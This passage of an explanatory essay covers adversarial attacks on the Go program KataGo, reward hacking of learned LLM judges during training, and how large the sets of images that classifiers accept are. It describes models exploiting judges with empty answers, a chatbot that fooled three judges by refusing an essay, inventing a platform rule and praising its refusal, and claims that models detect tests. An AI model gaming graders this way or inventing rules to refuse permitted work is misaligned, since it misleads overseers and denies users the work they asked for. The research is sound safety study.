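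Other Go programs share the weakness. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and others attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design KataGo follows, and won 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits. The cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only against KataGo and its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo.

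A good player can carry out the attack without a computer, although discovering it took a lot of computation. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by outsiders. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits too, and other players have since used rings against several more programs.

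### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring in progress, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a network using 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. Their group overlaps with the first team and works largely at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute. The table gives some of the results they compiled. The last column counts all the compute used to train an adversary, including the compute used for the earlier adversaries it started from.

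| Victim | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
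| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The original adversary's share is 10% here, not 14%, because Tseng and colleagues put the cost of training KataGo higher.)

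Training KataGo on known ring positions reduced the original adversary's win rate to 0%. Retraining the adversary with 8% as much computing as the defence used brought its win rate back up to 92%, and the new strategy was only a slight variation on the old one. Longer search lowered the rate, but after 17 months of this training KataGo still lost more than half its games at 65,536 visits.

The same defence was also vulnerable to an attack that does not involve a ring. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

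For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the researchers then retrained the adversary to attack the updated victim. Given enough search, the victims won more than 95% of games against the adversaries they had trained against. To test the final victim, the researchers also trained a new adversary, starting from an early version that did not yet use rings and had never played any of the intermediate victims. The new adversary found yet another kind of ring and won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim.

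These rings all look much alike to a person, and even an amateur can defend against them. The usual defence is to capture the stones inside the ring, though against the new adversary's ring a player only has to avoid filling their own last liberty. The networks seem to have learned particular rings without learning what the rings have in common. The nine rounds of training also made the network weaker in ordinary play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the original undefended network beat the final defended one in 66% of games. This loss of strength probably came more from the mixture of training games than from any necessary trade-off between robustness and strength.

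The defences did help at high visit counts. The new adversary's win rate against the ninth-round victim fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and training the adversary further brought little improvement. The gift attack also weakened when the victim searched more. Search can therefore protect a victim much better once it has trained on attacks, at least against an adversary trained with little compute. The ninth-round adversary, which took about five times as much compute to train as the new one, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

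The third defence replaced KataGo's mostly convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether convolution caused the vulnerability. Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to travel round a large ring. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which would fail on large groups. In a vision transformer, every point can draw on every other point within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, still won 2.5% of games, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

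The weakness therefore does not depend on convolution. A commenter who had suspected convolution conceded this on FAR.AI's forum post about the work, *Beyond the Board*. The result is weaker evidence about how much compute such attacks need, because the transformer had received about a fortieth of KataGo's training and the adversary took more compute to train than the transformer did. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that combining convolution with a transformer cut the original adversary's chance of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, in a test on positions from 24 of that adversary's games. But the test used an old attack, and KataGo's own patched networks had done well on that kind of test before retrained adversaries beat them.

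Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program that trains only against itself gets little practice against strategies it would not choose.

### Frozen victims, big budgets and the word "superhuman"

Some of the attack's success comes from the adversary practising against a network that could not change between games, whereas a person who lost to a ring once would probably recognise the next one. This makes the attack an unfair test of which player is cleverer. The unfairness matters less for safety, because developers often deploy models with fixed weights, and an attacker who can run a copy may practise on it for as long as the budget lasts. A victim that updates while it is under attack might do better, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying this. The KataGo project updated its network between 2022 and 2024, but only over months, and retrained adversaries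 kept beating it.

The first cyclic adversary took about 2,200 days of work on a single data-centre chip, or six years. An attacker has to do this work only once, and Pelrine's games show how little effort it takes to reuse the result. Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training could plausibly make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical. The obstacle appears to be finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing over the nine rounds as training against them. More efficient ways of finding varied attacks might therefore change the outcome.

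Critics have also argued that the best Go programs are not superhuman if strong people can beat them. This is partly a dispute about whether "superhuman" describes a program's typical games or its worst ones. Tseng and colleagues propose a separate term for the worst case, calling a system "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never step in and reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested qualifies, since an amateur could take over in a cyclic game and capture the stones inside the ring.

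KataGo is still stronger than any human in ordinary games, though by less than many people assumed. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He won the second game by 4.5 points with a head start of two stones. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다* (Cheon, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, calls this the first official win over KataGo by a professional. He won the last game by 11.5 points, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수* (Kwon, 2026) in the same paper. Shin apparently won by playing good Go, but he needed the two-stone head start, while Pelrine could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win with an attack based on a ring of stones.

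### KataGo in 2026

In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said the problem was "still unsolved" as a research problem. KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its developers have added so many examples. But rings combine with other complications in too many ways to list, and Wu expects some rare configuration with a large enough ring will still defeat the network.

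That summer KataGo switched to a transformer-based design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are average-case gains. The small vision transformer lost to ring attacks, so there is no reason to assume that the new networks are safe from them, though they may be harder to attack. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a newly trained adversary. The last known result of that kind is for the May 2024 network, which lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits.

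## Language models and learned judges, 2023 to 2026

Researchers deliberately built the adversaries that beat KataGo. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned that a system could find the errors in its own reward model without any such effort, because training rewards it for doing so. By 2023 developers were training chatbots with reward models of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's ratings of answers and then scores the chatbot's answers in their place. Developers also now use ordinary language models as judges to grade other models' work.

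### Helpers with blind spots

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) restated the 2016 argument for this setting. Most plans for aligning an advanced AI system, or getting it to do what people intend, use a second AI system to train or check it, which the essay calls the helper. If the helper's scores are the main system's reward, the main system learns to exploit the helper's weaknesses instead of doing what people want.

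The essay rates alignment plans by how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how strongly training pushes it to do so. Training on a learned reward model gets "medium" for ability and "high" for incentive. Imitating human examples gets "low" for incentive because there is no score to inflate, but it only brings a system to about human level. A tool that only inspects the finished system creates little incentive to exploit it, unless developers respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again. FAR.AI expects them to do that when the model is expensive, and each retry is another chance to produce a system that fools the check. The ratings are judgements and are not based on measurements.

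A commenter objected that ordinary human feedback already deals with the problem. When the main system starts exploiting the reward model, people rate some of the resulting bad answers, and the reward model learns to score them lower. The reward model only has to be right about the kind of answer the system currently gives. On this view, poor robustness just means that more ratings are needed, and larger models seem to need fewer. The reply was that the number of ratings could become enormous if people have to correct most exploits one at a time, and that correction stops working where people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The commenter agreed that the raters must be hard to fool.

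The disagreement is largely about whether people can correct exploits as fast as they appear in training. Two experiments from 2026 show how exploitation begins when nobody corrects the judges during training.

### How a model finds its judge's errors

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many language models used to judge answers against a reference solution sometimes accept a lone symbol, or an opening phrase with nothing after it. GPT-4o and Claude 4, which other researchers often treated as a gold standard, had the same fault. Such a flaw harms training only if the model being trained happens to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

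Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out when that happens. Suppose a model produces *N* answers at each step of training, gives a particular empty answer with probability *p*, and faces a judge that accepts it with probability *F*. The number of rewarded empty answers per step, which they call the exposure, is

*N* × *p* × *F*.

If a model generates 256 answers per training step, 4% of them are empty, and the judge accepts 60% of the empty ones, then empty answers earn about six rewards per step. Each reward makes the model more likely to give an empty answer again, so the number of rewards per step rises. An error that the judge would always make earns no rewards if the model never triggers it.

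To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate program checked whether the answers were correct, but the model did not receive its results. They tried seven judges and 14 kinds of empty answer. The original model almost never gave such answers (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers added them to a preliminary round of training, where each kind made up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. The model then exploited its judge in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first kind of empty answer to take over was the one with the highest exposure, and in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often.

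The judges' accuracy in ordinary tests did not predict how easily they could be exploited. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, scored 97.9% in ordinary tests, compared with 93.3% for the original. Yet it accepted a single opening bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, while the original did so on 13%. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

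Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem and rewards it according to how far it beats them. On an easy problem, a trick that gets accepted gains little because most of the other answers are right. On a hard problem, where nearly all the others fail, training reinforced the trick about 2.6 times as strongly. Developers thus face the greatest risk on tasks that their model cannot yet do without such tricks.

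Blocking a known trick did little to protect the judge. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the trick that had worked before, and the model began using a different one only 10 and 20 training steps later than in the original runs.

Three runs without planted answers showed no exploitation, so the experiment explains which flaw a model will find first but not how often models find flaws on their own.

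### A model that fooled three judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale studied general requests, such as writing an essay, where no program can check the answer. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the true standard and marked answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned to predict its marks. The researchers then trained three chatbots to get high marks from the smaller judges and had the large model grade the results.

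When chatbots trained against judges that gave a mark straight away, their marks from the training judge rose almost to 9, while their marks from gpt-oss-120b rose for a time and then collapsed. This classic outcome occurred despite a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot, a common safeguard that FAR.AI had thought might be enough.

Training chatbots against a small judge that reasoned before giving a mark produced answers that fooled a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, as well. The larger judge's marks rose slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps, and reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem until Liu and colleagues read the answers. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, one chatbot refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal as correct. It used the same strategy in more than 100 answers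 that the researchers inspected. They rewrote the larger judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but it still gave high marks.

The same chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, also did very well on a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. In creative writing, it beat the benchmark's reference model 89.6% of the time, which put it between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two chatbots did much worse there, so the result may depend on the starting model.

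This result is the best evidence so far for the 2016 fear, because nobody was trying to fool the judge. It offers mixed evidence in the dispute over human feedback. A person who asked for an essay and got a made-up rule would have marked the answer down at once, as the commenter's argument requires. But a developer who used a second AI judge to monitor the first would have seen only improvement. FAR.AI had suggested using several independent helpers in the hope that at least one would resist, but had warned that the same trick often works on different models, as it did on three here.

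In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned that models are learning to game their grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) presents the lectures as an alarm about AI outsmarting human control within three years. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. This goes beyond what either experiment showed. The small model that Lyu and colleagues trained did not need to detect that it was being judged, because it repeated whatever earned a reward. A model that recognises a test could deliberately look for weaknesses, even in a judge it had never encountered.

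Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published the same month. But Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

### Do bigger judges and longer reasoning help?

Liu and colleagues tested judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave marks without reasoning. With a larger judge, chatbots improved for longer and reached a higher peak, but every chatbot's performance eventually collapsed. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a written marking scheme for each request brought its marks closer to the true standard but did not stop the chatbots from exploiting it.

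They also varied how much the judges reasoned. Chatbots exploited judges that reasoned for about 43 tokens (short pieces of text) most crudely, and judges that used about 200 did better. The chatbots that learned to fool gpt-oss-120b, even at its highest reasoning setting, were trained with the judges that used nearly 1,000. Longer reasoning therefore prevented the easy tricks but not a more difficult one, much as deeper search made KataGo harder to beat without making it safe.

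These judges had completely different effects in training, but a standard test would not have revealed the difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the best judge that reasoned scored 89.3, and the 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8.

Among the judges that Lyu and colleagues examined, size was a poor predictor of how often a judge accepted empty answers. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, was built specifically to compare answers and accepted each of the 14 empty answers on at most 0.4% of problems. A general-purpose model with 35 billion parameters, released in 2026, accepted the lone bracket on 84.7%. Another general-purpose model from the same family and year, with 27 billion parameters, accepted each empty answer on at most 1.5%.

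That last figure could mean that newer judges are becoming robust, or only that they have been exposed to these particular tricks, which had been public since 2025. Training can remove known tricks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* trained judges to reject solutions cut off after their first segment, which greatly reduced the error without harming ordinary performance. But KataGo's patches also stopped old attacks without stopping retrained ones. A fair test of a repaired judge would be an adaptive attack, designed or retrained against the repair. A convenient way to run one is to train a new model against the judge and see what the model learns.

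In its essay, FAR.AI expected more capable systems to be somewhat harder to attack. Pre-training image classifiers on more data, for instance, makes them more robust. But defending classifiers against attack reduced their accuracy on ordinary images. A leading defended classifier of 2022 classified 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, a level that undefended ones had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI proposed comparing how fast robustness and ordinary performance improve as systems grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between average-case and worst-case performance widens even while each new system is harder to fool than the last.

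Attackers also improve, and they may not need to match the judge. "Concrete Problems" called for the checking agent to be more powerful than the agent it checks. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the judge was larger and generally more capable than the 8-billion-parameter chatbot, but the chatbot still beat it, because it only had to find one kind of answer that the judge got wrong. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, and neither experiment trained a model against the strongest judges of late 2026, which may resist attack for longer.

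### Almost every picture is nearly a cat

If training finds these errors so readily, there are presumably many of them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how many there are for image classifiers, and argue that the result is a form of misalignment between machine and human perception.

Researchers considered all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence, and asked how many dimensions that set has. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. To sample the set, they started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network was confident that it showed a cat. The samples still looked like noise.

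One of their measures of dimension uses the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, this measure gives 10. It gave about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The "exponential" in the title refers to the number of distinguishable images, which grows exponentially with dimension.

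This would explain why every image lies close to every class. A random point in a room is usually far from a given thread, nearer to a given sheet of cardboard, and almost touching a block of foam that nearly fills the room. In a simplified model, where the set has *d* dimensions in a space of *D*, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set is about

(*D* − *d*) / 6,

plus a further amount if the set is not wide enough to reach the image in the directions it does fill. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. With *D* = 3,072, this first part is about 509 when *d* is 20, and 2 when *d* is 3,060.

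In simulations of the simplified model, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50, which is still too large for the changes to be invisible. It means changing each number by about 0.13 on average, four times the usual limit for attacks on these pictures. The measurements on real networks are more persuasive because the distance there fell towards zero as the dimension rose.

Salvatore and colleagues made those measurements on 18 networks, from undefended ones to some of the most robust available. The networks that resisted attacks best had sets of lower dimension, and random images lay further from those sets. Even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions by the first measure, 25 times as many as the photographs. In a network that withstood standard attacks on 71% of pictures, a person could recognise samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions as a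 horse, a dog or a deer.

More varied training data alone did not shrink the sets. CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of pictures and text to match one with the other, had sets with more than 135,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions. The figure was about the same whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

The correlation across 18 networks does not establish that accepting a smaller set of inputs makes a network more robust. Defensive training might produce both the robustness and the smaller sets, and nobody had trained these networks to have smaller sets. Training them to do so and then attacking them would test the cause directly. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because the researchers sampled everything the network accepts but used only photographs of cats for people, who also recognise cats in drawings and through a good deal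 of noise.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that aligning AI with human values could be even harder, because a system would have to behave well across an exponentially large range of situations. They are arguing by analogy, since they took measurements only on images. Researchers can collect photographs of cats and count the dimensions of that set, but they have no comparable collection of everything people would approve of. Also, a network's mistaking noise for a cat doesn't show what goals it would pursue if it classified its input correctly.

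### Is this alignment or security?

Many researchers would therefore classify adversarial examples as a security problem. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice is misusing it, whatever goals it was trained to have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, treat robustness as a defence against misuse because it makes a system's behaviour more stable without trying to change its goals. They add that a perfectly robust system would be impossible to redirect, so robustness could make matters worse if the system's goals were badly chosen to begin with. The border between safety and security is partly a matter of convention, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) notes that some security specialists count AI safety as a branch of their field.

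In its essay, FAR.AI accepts much of the objection. It doesn't expect a catastrophe to come directly from someone fooling an AI system, and it thinks an aligned system that outsiders can exploit is not necessarily dangerous. It is mainly concerned about the helper, whose scores are used to train the main system. An optimiser can find the same errors in the helper that an attacker would, and so train the main system towards the wrong thing. In Redwood's terms, a failure of capability in the helper can lead to a failure of intent in the main system.

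The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reply most directly, because it had neither an attacker nor planted tricks. Lyu and colleagues found a mechanism that supports it, though they had to plant the tricks to observe it. The attacks on KataGo mainly concern security, since the adversary's only purpose was to beat KataGo. The measurements by Salvatore and colleagues do too, because the researchers searched for the misclassified images themselves. Whether the empty answers in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* are a security problem depends on who submits them. A student might submit one to cheat an automatic grader, but a model that is rewarded for one during training learns to give more of them.

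Neither training experiment shows that a model acquired a lasting goal of deceiving people, the form of misalignment many researchers fear most. Even so, the distinction between an outside attacker and a model in training matters in practice. A company can hide a judge from outsiders or limit how often they query it, but the model it is training has to submit hundreds of answers to the judge at every step.
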